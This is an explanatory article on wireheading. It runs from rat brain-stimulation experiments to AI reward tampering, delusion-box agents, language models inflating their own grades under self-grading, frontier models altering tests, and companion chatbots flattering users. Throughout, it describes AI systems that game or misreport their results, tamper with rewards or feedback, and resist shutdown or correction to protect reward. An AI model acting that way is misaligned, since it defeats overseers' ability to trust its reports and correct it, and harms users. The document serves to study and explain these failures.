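# Wireheading in AI systems and AI companions

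## What is wireheading?

Wireheading means raising a reward signal directly, without bringing about the good that the signal normally tracks. A reward signal is whatever quantity reinforces behaviour. In an animal it is activity in the brain's reward system, and in a machine-learning program it is a number that the program is trained to increase. The word comes from science fiction about people who run a current into their own brains for pleasure, which drew on experiments with rats in the 1950s. AI researchers later used the word for programs that get reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing their task. Its newest use concerns AI companions, which are chatbots that people turn to for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company sells them for that purpose. The worry is that a chatbot trained to please people will learn to make them feel satisfied without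 doing them much good.

### Rats, levers and electrodes

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident in 1953, at McGill University in Montreal. In the account that Thompson (1999) reprints in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Olds was aiming an electrode at a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat he missed. He gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it entered one corner of a large box, and it kept going back to that corner. By the second day, he could steer it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped track with mash at both ends and the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the food.

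Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, tested the observation by measuring how often rats would stimulate themselves. Each rat had an electrode in its brain and a lever that switched on the current. Three hours with a working lever alternated with thirty minutes in which the lever did nothing. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the experimenters divided the time into 30-second windows and counted the share in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of school revision notes, gives the figures for the fifteen rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the forebrain, responded in 75–92% of windows with the current on and in 6–21% with it off. A rat with its electrode in the caudate,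 another forebrain structure, responded in 4% of windows whether the current was on or off. Two rats with electrodes in a part of the midbrain never pressed the lever while it worked but pressed it in 21–31% of windows when it did not, which looks like avoidance. One or two animals per site is weak evidence for a map of the brain, but the septal result is hard to attribute to chance.

The high pressing rates that later writers quote come from Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. By then Olds was using a pedal that gave at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again for more. Without current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With current, the rate depended on which part of the brain was stimulated. It was about 200 presses an hour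 at the front of the forebrain, often 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 in one part of the midbrain.

To test whether the current merely set off a compulsive movement in a cramped box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of the day, before any brain stimulation, his rats took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they were learning a route in order to get something. They would also cross an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they put up with more pain on the way than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear to reach a meal.

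The effect could wear off through tolerance, in which repeated exposure weakens it, or through satiation, in which an animal has had enough for now. Popular accounts often confuse the two when they say that it never wears off. The rat evidence against tolerance is fairly good, since Olds's animals, tested for an hour a day, usually kept up the same rate for as many months as he tested them. Satiation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had found their strongest effect in 1954, did become satiated. It pressed about 1,000 times in a single daily hour, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Mice showed no satiety effect in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine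 Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, a 2013 experiment in which they pressed a lever to stimulate dopamine-releasing cells with laser light.

Olds's first lever-pressing rat had been stimulating itself about every five seconds. When he switched off the current, it tried the lever about seven times and went to sleep. This result is quoted less often.

There are few human cases. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University in New Orleans began putting electrodes into the brains of institutionalised patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia or depression. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he hoped to locate the source of these disorders and perhaps cure them. His best-known subject is a man known as B-19. BBC's *The science of addiction* reports that Heath put electrodes in B-19's brain in 1970, partly in an attempt to "cure" him of homosexuality,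 and that B-19 pressed the button that stimulated his brain over 1,000 times a session. It calls the experiment "shabby and shameful". According to Heath's 1972 report, B-19 described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested each time someone took the unit away. In 1986 Portenoy and others described a woman who could adjust the current of her implant at home. She spent entire days doing so, neglected her family and her own hygiene, and had an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial by the time her relatives intervened.

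Those two cases are famous because they are extreme, and other patients had milder experiences. Surgeons tried septal stimulation for chronic pain. The review *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that stronger current brought one group of patients well-being and relaxation, while another surgeon noted flushing and nausea. In one series of six patients, only one got satisfactory relief, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that surgeons mostly abandoned the site.

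Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead". In his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* and the related *Known Space* stories, a wirehead has an implant that stimulates the pleasure centre of the brain, and usually dies from neglecting food and other needs. Niven's characters explain the habit by pointing to rats that pressed a lever until they starved. In some later experiments that offered food and stimulation side by side for a limited time each day, laboratory rats did give up food to the point of starvation. Niven's fiction also includes the tasp, a device that stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance. It requires no surgery and can be used without that person's consent.

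### Wanting and liking

The evidence so far is how often rats pressed a lever, and Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, have argued for some three decades that it is unsafe to infer pleasure from this. Most people who hear about the rats assume that an animal pressing 5,000 times an hour must be in bliss, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain". On Berridge and Robinson's account, reward has separable parts. Liking is the pleasure taken in an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it. They use "wanting" to mean an urge that cues set off, which can conflict with what a person has soberly decided to do.

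To test this, experimenters have to measure liking and wanting separately. As *On the physiology of jouissance* explains, they judge a rat's liking by its facial reactions to a taste, some of which are common to several species, and its wanting by how hard it will work for the reward. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes how his group injected tiny amounts of drugs, some of which act on the brain's opioid system, into structures deep in the rat's forebrain, such as the nucleus accumbens. Injections inside certain patches of about a cubic millimetre, which he calls hedonic hotspots, doubled or tripled the liking reactions. The same injections elsewhere in the structure did not increase liking and sometimes reduced it, but they still sharply increased wanting. Dopamine, the chemical messenger most people associate with pleasure, increased wanting but not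 liking, even inside a hotspot.

Side effects of some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease provide similar evidence in humans. The drugs act directly on dopamine receptors, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling, shopping, sex or hobbies. The compulsions usually fade when doctors lower the dose or stop the drug. These patients do not seem to enjoy the activities more than before, but they describe intense wants that often disturb them.

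The theory explains a result of the electrode experiments that puzzled researchers in the 1960s. Many of the strongest sites were in the lateral hypothalamus, where current also activates the dopamine system. When experimenters gave rats free pulses there, the animals began to eat, drink or mate. Psychologists at the time thought that hunger and thirst were unpleasant and that reward was relief from them. An electrode that seemed to increase hunger should therefore have been a punishment, yet the rats worked for it. If the current produces wanting, that would explain both why the rats ate, drank or mated and why they worked for more pulses. Berridge concludes that such electrodes "may actually not have caused much pleasure".

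The stimulation may have been pleasurable. B-19 spoke of pleasure, and some of Heath's other patients reported feeling alert and well. These reports are weak evidence because they came from psychiatric patients talking to the doctor who had implanted their electrodes, but no other subjects could describe what they felt. The evidence does rule out using the rate of pressing as a measure of pleasure, so a rate that holds steady for months cannot establish that any pleasure held steady too.

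Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction. They hold that in vulnerable people repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-responsive, sometimes for years, while liking need not increase. In their newest statement of the theory, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), they answer critics who accept that dopamine is central to cocaine and amphetamine addiction but doubt that it is central to opioid addiction. The critics point to brain scans in which heroin produced a euphoric high but no measurable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans are insensitive and that the subjects were long-term users on methadone, in whom a response would be hard to detect. They concede that the human data are scant and partly contradictory.

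According to the theory, the gap between wanting and liking widens because wanting grows, and people need not come to enjoy the drug less. An earlier review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, agrees with a critic that there is little evidence that liking usually declines in addicts. Looking for the same pattern elsewhere requires measuring wanting and liking separately, as one trial has since done with chatbot users.

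### Reward in machines

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, works much like Olds's box. A program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The program doesn't need to feel anything for this to work.

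For chess the designers can compute that number from the result of the game. Nobody can write a formula for a good conversation, so developers ask people. Human raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one, and from many such choices a second program, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. In the standard version the scores predict the choice through a simple formula. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

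1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model scores these answers in place of the raters, and no person reads most of them.

The model's score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something valuable that is hard to measure. It stands in for a rater's approval, which in turn stands in for whether the answer helped. Minutes of conversation are another proxy, and they are cheaper to use because they need no raters.

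Proxies tend to fail when they are optimized hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, a rating might reflect both how helpful an answer is and other things raters like, such as a confident tone or a compliment. Among a few ordinary answers, the helpful ones will mostly get the highest ratings. But a program that searches millions of possible answers for the highest rating will find those in which the other things are strongest, and past some point it can raise the rating further while helpfulness stays the same or drops.

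### A working definition

The rats, the patients and the learning programs have enough in common for one definition with four elements:

1. A signal normally tracks some good.
2. Something raises the signal directly, by a route that bypasses the good.
3. The good does not follow.
4. The raised signal reinforces the behaviour that raised it, so that the behaviour recurs.

Each condition rules out a case that isn't wireheading. A hungry rat that runs to an empty food cup gets no food, but it has only made a mistake, because nothing tampered with the signal. One of the six pain patients in the series had severe pain from cancer in his spine and hip, and felt none while the current ran. The surgeon had acted directly on his brain, but relief was the good he needed, so this was medicine. A stray pulse that produces a pleasant sensation nobody seeks again is also excluded, because it reinforces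 nothing.

The definition deliberately omits pleasure. A reward signal is whatever reinforces behavior, and if Berridge is right about the electrodes, a creature can wirehead thoroughly without enjoying it much.

The first case is a person acting on their own brain, like the woman of 1986. Olds wrote in a later essay that many researchers saw the reward regions as the brain's counterparts of the good things in everyday life. Activity there normally accompanies food, sex and other things an animal needs. The woman's implant produced that activity without any of them, and she kept using the dial while neglecting her household and her health. Her case has all four elements, and she suffered much of the harm herself.

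An AI that changes its own reward fits the definition almost as well. For example, a program might earn a point for every parcel it sorts, with the points stored in a file it can edit. If it writes a large number into the file, its reward goes up without any parcels being sorted, and training makes the edit more likely next time. Researchers have given this case several formal definitions, which differ in what they count as interference. The people who wanted their parcels sorted lose out, but the definition does not require the program itself to lose anything.

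The term "wireheading" is used more loosely for an AI that acts on its user. Suppose a companion chatbot learns from ratings or time spent, and warmth and flattery raise both. The signal is now the user's feeling of being understood, which in ordinary life usually means that somebody knows you and will turn up when you need them. The chatbot produces this feeling, though the person who would turn up may not exist. The feeling brings the user back, and the chatbot is rewarded when the user returns, so both learn to repeat the exchange. This is closer to Niven's tasp than to his implant, because somebody else controls the device.

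Still, this is wireheading only by analogy. A chatbot affects its user through words, which the user may disbelieve. Novels and films stir feelings the same way and are not usually called wireheading. It is also harder to establish that the good is missing. We can check whether a parcel has been sorted, but an evening with a chatbot might leave someone calmer, better rested and readier to call a friend, or it might replace the call. Two elements of the definition, the directness of the route and the absence of the good, therefore become matters of degree, so a companion can wirehead its user more or less. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man into staying another hour is closer to wireheading than one that persuades him to visit his sister, and the same product could do both.

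## How can an AI system wirehead itself, and how does this relate to reward hacking?

The parcel-sorting program that can edit its own points can raise its score by sorting parcels, as its designers intended, or by changing the points directly. Researchers distinguish the intended reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the implemented reward, which is the number the code issues based on sensor readings. Training uses only the implemented reward, so a system can learn to raise that number without doing what the designers want.

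### Three places to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses "reward hacking" for any way of getting reward without doing the task, and divides it into two kinds. In reward gaming, an agent (a program that chooses actions to increase some quantity) exploits a mistake in how its designers specified the reward. In reward tampering, it changes the process that produces the reward.

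An agent might interfere with the process that produces its reward at three points. It could change the reward function, the rule that turns a situation into a number, for instance by hacking the computer that runs it. If the reward function is trained on people's feedback, the agent could manipulate those people or stop them from giving feedback. It could also feed the reward function false inputs. For example, a robot could glue a picture of the finished job in front of its own camera.

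Their running example is a simulated world of square tiles in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds about. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives

reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area),

where *d* starts at +1 and *r* at −1. But these two settings sit on tiles in the same world, and each flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. The tiles stand in for a fact about every real robot, which is that its reward program runs on a computer somewhere in its surroundings.

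Suppose the world contains one diamond and five rocks. An agent that does not tamper with its reward brings in the diamond and earns 1 per time step from then on. If the agent first steps on the rock tile, it changes *r* to +1 and can then bring in the five rocks and earn 5. Under the original formula, which the user intended, those rocks are worth −5. If the agent also brings in the diamond, the observed reward is 6 and the intended reward is −4.

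A standard agent that can predict the effect of the tile will step on it. It compares plans by predicting where each one leads and adding up the rewards it would receive along the way, and after the flip every rock increases that total. The detour to the tile takes a few steps that bring no reward, but this matters little in a long episode.

Everitt and Hutter analyse this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions to states of the world and from there to rewards. In this example, the agent's actions can affect its reward through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, as the user intends, or through the setting on the tile. Everitt and Hutter define a tampering incentive as present when an agent can affect something that influences its reward other than through the agent's own later choices. The incentive exists at every level of ability, because the diagram does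 not include how capable the agent is. Whether a given agent acts on it also depends on its training data, its algorithm and chance.

### Judging a plan by today's reward

The obvious defence is to lock the reward function away or encrypt it. Everitt and Hutter don't expect this to hold as agents become more capable, and they prefer to remove the motive. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran into the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His agent scores every imagined future by the reward function it has now, whatever function will be in force when that future arrives. The two agents therefore add up different things:

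- standard agent: Σ R(*Sₖ*; *Θₖ*)
- current-reward agent: Σ R(*Sₖ*; *Θₜ*)

Here *Sₖ* is the predicted arrangement of rocks and diamonds at a future step *k*, *Θₖ* is the pair of settings in force at that step, and *Θₜ* is the pair in force now.

In the example, *r* is −1 when the agent makes its plan. A current-reward agent therefore values flipping the tile and bringing in the rocks at −5, or −4 if it also brings in the diamond. It values bringing in only the diamond at 1, so it does that. It would collect more reward if the current settings were different, but its actions take effect only after those settings are fixed.

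Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and the agent could change the rule by pushing words around. The standard agent soon learned to earn more reward by changing the rule and collecting rocks, while the current-reward agent left the rule alone. The standard agent earned more reward but collected far fewer diamonds, so anyone who watched only the reward would have picked the wrong agent. In this toy test, though, the experimenters knew in advance where the tampering could happen and built the agent to respond to the rule in force at the time.

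The general requirement is that the agent can look up what reward a situation would bring without entering it first. This is easy when the reward function is an ordinary computer program.

Designers face a harder choice about what the agent should assume about its own future. An agent that foresees a change to its settings also foresees that it will then pursue a different goal, so it has a reason to protect its current settings. This helps guard against accidents and vandals, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist designers who want to correct a mistake. The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current settings will never change. It has no motive to stop a correction, but it also has none to prevent accidental damage to its reward function or to avoid actions its designers will regret. Everitt and Hutter imagine such an agent starting a diamond-making process that is hard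 to stop. The agent may be able to predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later withdraw the reward for more, but it starts the process anyway because its current settings reward making diamonds.

### Tampering with the people who give feedback

When people's judgements train the reward function, the agent can also wirehead itself by influencing that training. Everitt and Hutter give a small example. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and an expert has just truthfully told the agent that it's diamonds. The agent has two moves left and earns a reward of 1 each time it gathers something that matches the latest advice. It finds a diamond in a quarter of its attempts, but can always pick up a rock. It can also spend a move consulting a fool, who says "rock" whatever the user wants.

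If the agent looks for diamonds twice, it can expect 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it consults the fool and then picks up a rock, it gets 0 + 1 = 1. A standard agent therefore consults the fool, because the fool's advice is easier to satisfy.

One repair is to have the agent score plans by the advice it already holds. It then gives the rock plan 0, because that advice was "diamond". A second is to have it score plans by the feedback it would have gathered by following some safe course of action. A third is to have it treat the user's preference as a fixed fact and each piece of advice as evidence about it. The fool's advice then has no effect, since he says the same thing in every case, but this works only if the designers have correctly described how reliable each adviser is. That is hard to do with human raters, especially when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings and can influence how those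 users judge it.

### False inputs and the delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) contains the best-known version of the problem of false inputs. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the outside world and a small program that the box runs on incoming observations. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would use it.

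An agent that maximises reward programs the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Call that probability *P*, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, where the second term makes the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

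*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

The threshold is about 67% if honest work yields an average reward of 0.5 and about 91% if it yields 0.9, so the agent needs to be more certain when it is already doing well.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because it detects success only through its observations and can often fake these faster than it can reach the goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which aims to predict its inputs correctly, uses the box to feed itself a sequence with no surprises. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which aims to learn as much as possible about its world, has no lasting use for the box, since the box can return only what the agent put in. This exception is of limited help to designers, because an agent that cares only about learning is not much use for practical tasks such as sorting parcels. Ring and Orseau support most of these claims with informal arguments rather than strict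 proofs.

A reward-maximising agent that wireheads itself has been compared to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive accurate information about everything but its reward, because the reward is all it needs to overwrite. Agents that pursue goals or try to make accurate predictions have to replace their observations, so they lose accurate information about the world.

Ring and Orseau also consider a reward-maximising agent whose surroundings can alter its code, which means that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified version of this case, they argue that the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Having wireheaded itself, it already gets the maximum reward at every step, and it can lose that only if something changes or replaces it. Such an agent may not be harmless, because it would have a reason to stop anyone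 who might switch it off.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the experiment of Olds and Milner. His remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. Everitt and Hutter show how this would work in a version of their grid where the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can cover parts of its view with pictures of diamonds. A reward based on the latest image counts these fakes as real. But the agent also has to predict what it will see next, including what it will see if the pictures come off, so it has reason to keep track of where the real diamond is. A reward based on that record doesn't count the fakes. The designers must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If they misread them, the agent can gain reward by getting into a state of belief that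 the reward function scores too highly.

### Where wireheading ends and other reward hacking begins

Researchers mostly treat wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, but they distinguish it from other kinds in different ways. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat it as the subset in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function works as designed, but its designers chose the wrong thing to measure.

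In Everitt and Hutter's scheme the nearest equivalent is reward tampering, and the strictest reading would count only tampering with the reward function itself.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) says an agent wireheads when it takes control of a narrow measurement channel instead of pursuing its goal, so that the channel no longer measures what people set it up to measure. In his example, an AI must raise air pressure. It is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, or if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Armstrong thinks it is not wireheading if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide. The barometer readings are then correct, since the pressure has risen. People presumably wanted better weather and did not get it, but the AI changed something as large as what they asked it to change.

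A milder case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a program that learned to maximise the score steered its boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because the boat was supposed to hit targets. He adds that the same trick would look more like wireheading in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect how well the player runs a whole city.

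The table applies the three schemes to four cases. Armstrong discusses the first three himself, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Case | Africa and Ting | Everitt and Hutter | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rewrites its reward counter | Wireheading | Tampering with the reward function | Wireheading |
| An AI puts a pressurised dome around each barometer | Wireheading | Tampering with the inputs | Wireheading |
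| A boat circles to collect points | Other reward hacking | Reward gaming | Probably not wireheading |
| A chatbot flatters the people who rate it | Depends on whether flattery interferes with the rating | Tampering with feedback, or gaming | Depends on whether the ratings still measure help |

The first three rows are easy to classify, unless one uses the strictest definition of tampering, which excludes the barometers. Flattery is harder because the same words could be either gaming or tampering. If developers have finished training a reward model and it happens to score compliments highly, a chatbot that compliments users is gaming, because it exploits a flaw in a fixed rule. If the ratings come from users as they talk, and compliments make them less careful judges, the chatbot is tampering, because it changes the source of its feedback. Some researchers now study such behaviour under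 a separate name, social reward hacking.

The boundary is blurred in simpler cases too. Armstrong points out that the domes could grow and merge until one dome covers the planet, at which point the AI has done what it was asked to do. Everitt and Hutter at one point call input tampering a kind of gaming, because the false input only fools the reward function. Researchers also classify the original rats differently. Everitt and Hutter list them under tampering with the reward function, while Hibbard compares them to a box that alters inputs.

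Specification gaming and Goodhart's law are broader terms than wireheading. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) covers any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying another's homework. Armstrong argues that every case of wireheading is an instance of Goodhart's law, but that some instances are not wireheading. A school that drills pupils for an exam is one example, which is not normally wireheading because drilling is a kind of teaching. He also stresses that whether something counts as wireheading depends on what people wanted. If two teams care only about which program gets the higher score, a program that takes over the scoreboard has done what they wanted.

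A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone needs the distinction, since a reward that matches the real goal would fix every such failure. Africa and Ting give a good answer, which is that the failures need different fixes. Better specification helps with the boat, but not with a program that can type in its own score. However well the designers describe that program's task, they need to keep the score out of its reach. Conversely, a current-reward agent won't flip the tile, but it will faithfully pursue a formula that was wrong to begin with.

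### Would a capable system do it?

Everything so far assumes that the agent cares about its reward. Many people take this for granted because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is a mistake, one he made himself while writing his doctorate on reinforcement learning.

On Turner's account, reward is an event during training that strengthens whatever led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's processing is about rubbish and bins, so that processing gets stronger. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. It could now press the button itself, but nothing in its training has made it want to. If it is clever enough, it can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that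 cares about buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. A robot that wants a clean floor would therefore avoid the button. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason. They care about particular things, such as their dogs, and can see that wireheading would make them stop caring about those things.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek it, just as evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly aim at other things. If only agents that reach a goal get reward, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, it also selects for reaching red objects. We therefore can't tell from the selection alone which of these the agent will end up pursuing.

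He allows for exceptions. If an agent already acts on thoughts like "this will be rewarded", training will strengthen those thoughts, which he describes as a path to wireheading. He expects capable agents to care about reward somewhat, but as a secondary motive. He advises trainers to keep the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. He limits the argument mainly to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a planner that predicts rewards, and says he hasn't analysed what changes when training starts from a language model.

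Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is trained on a lot of text about exams, benchmarks, graders and rewards. It may therefore already have thoughts about the score that reinforcement learning can strengthen from the start, unlike the robot with the rubbish.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent, one that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans accordingly. They imagine a box whose screen shows a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the screen and the hypothesis that it is whatever number the camera reads. If testing takes little effort, a good planner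 will put a sheet of paper with a high number in front of the camera and learn that the second hypothesis is correct. It then has a reason to control the camera and keep people from interfering with it, much as in Ring and Orseau's case. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty about its own goal and does not initially strongly favour the screen hypothesis.

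The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions do. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward will tamper if it can, and Turner accepts this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. The arguments differ on whether training real systems produces anything like it. Today's chatbots don't fit either case neatly, so neither argument settles what they will care about. Developers often train them by the kind of methods Turner had in mind, but the trained chatbots can also write out a plan, think about who will grade it, and act on what they conclude.

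### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting (UK AI Security Institute and Ateneo de Manila University) gave language models an easy opportunity to wirehead. Developers increasingly ask models to criticise and grade their own answers during training. If a model's grade for its own answer is also its reward, it can give itself full marks without hacking anything.

They first prove that it would pay. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose that three things hold. Some action always produces a reward of 1 whatever the state of the task, honest work earns at most some amount *q* below 1 on average, and the manipulating action is available at every step. If later rewards count for less by a factor *γ* per step, an agent that always manipulates collects

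1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*).

An agent that takes one honest step and then manipulates its reward forever collects at most *q* + *γ* / (1 − *γ*). An agent that manipulates from the start collects at least 1 − *q* more, which is greater than zero. With *q* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.9, the totals are 9.2 and 10. The proof is correct but establishes little, because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. It also covers only the best possible behaviour, not whether a model will find that behaviour in training.

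For that they ran an experiment. They trained two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. A standard measure called ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, supplied the true score for the summaries. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

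- In Control, the model answered and received the true score as its reward.
- In Honest, the model answered and then graded itself, but its reward was still the true score.
- In Selfgrade, the model answered and graded itself, and its grade was the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward, not from self-grading itself.

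When Llama wrote summaries under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. So the models greatly overrated their summaries even when doing so brought no reward, and tying reward to the grades added roughly 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves slightly too low.

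Inflation under Selfgrade was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks invite more wireheading because honest effort has a lower expected reward, which makes the certain reward more attractive. A simpler explanation is that a model that always gives itself 1 has an inflation equal to one minus its true score, so inflation has to be small wherever the model is usually right. ROUGE scores also tend to be low even for good summaries, which share only some of their words with the reference, so a model that gives its decent summary a high grade overestimates the ROUGE score even if it judges the summary correctly. These points affect the comparison between tasks and the 0.55 figure more than the main result, which is that the same prompts led to much higher grades once the grades counted as reward.

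On arithmetic under Selfgrade, Mistral got about 75% of the answers right while still inflating its grades. Wireheading can therefore be partial, and a system may do a fair amount of the work correctly and still overstate its results.

The result fits Turner's picture. The training method was of the kind he discusses, and the models needed no desire for reward. Sometimes they happened to write a high grade, the high grade was rewarded, and training made high grades more common. The models could also raise their own reward from the first round, which is what he warns against. The experiment therefore shows how easily training can produce the habit of inflating grades, but it doesn't test whether a model that had first learned to care about good summaries would pick it up. Africa and Ting acknowledge that their models are small and the manipulation is about as simple as it could be. They also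 warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### Frontier models and cheap rewards

By 2026, developers and outside evaluators had repeatedly seen the most capable models hack their rewards, most often in programming tasks, without needing a special test to reveal it. Some models wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem, which is reward gaming. Others interfered with the tests, or with the program that scored or timed their work, which is tampering in Everitt and Hutter's sense. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues had written that this kind of hacking was beyond the agents of the time in most environments.

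These cases show that capable systems will cheat, but they don't show why. A model might alter a test because it values the score, because it thinks passing the test is what the user asked for, because a high score helps it achieve something else, or because training rewarded the trick before and it has become a habit. Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to tell which explanation is right. For example, a model that writes "I need to pass the grader" might want to pass for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

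Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has suggested that if some models come to value reward for its own sake, developers could deliberately satisfy that desire where doing so is easy, such as by recording a high number in a file. A model that can get the number only by cheating has a reason to cheat and to hide it. It has much less to gain from cheating if it expects to get the number anyway, so long as it does nothing dangerous. In effect, the developers would let the AI wirehead a little, under supervision, so that it has no need to fight them for control of its reward.

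The approach has some practical difficulties. The model has to believe the promise, so developers would have to keep it consistently. Giving full reward during training also reinforces whatever the model was doing at the time, including poor work, so developers would have to give the reward when the model no longer learns from it. And a model that gets full reward whether or not it tries may stop trying.

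Most importantly, the desire must be one that can be satisfied. Whether Olds's rats became sated depended on where the electrode was. A model's desire for a high score on its current task takes little to satisfy, but a desire to be as certain as possible of receiving reward forever can never be fully satisfied, because the model could always make that reward slightly more secure.

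## How can training for engagement or approval push users towards wireheading?

If a chatbot's reward comes from how long people stay or how they rate its replies, its users are part of the reward process. A company can keep the chatbot away from the file that holds its reward, but the chatbot can still influence its users. It can raise its reward by serving them better or by changing them, for example by making them easier to please or making it harder for them to stop using it.

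Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that gain it short-term reward but harm the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a good rating. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a tender goodnight message brings people back, it earns more reward, and training makes such messages more common. Kirk and colleagues think the effect may be most worrying when it is unintended, because people can at least recognise an outside threat, such as a romance fraudster, and take precautions.

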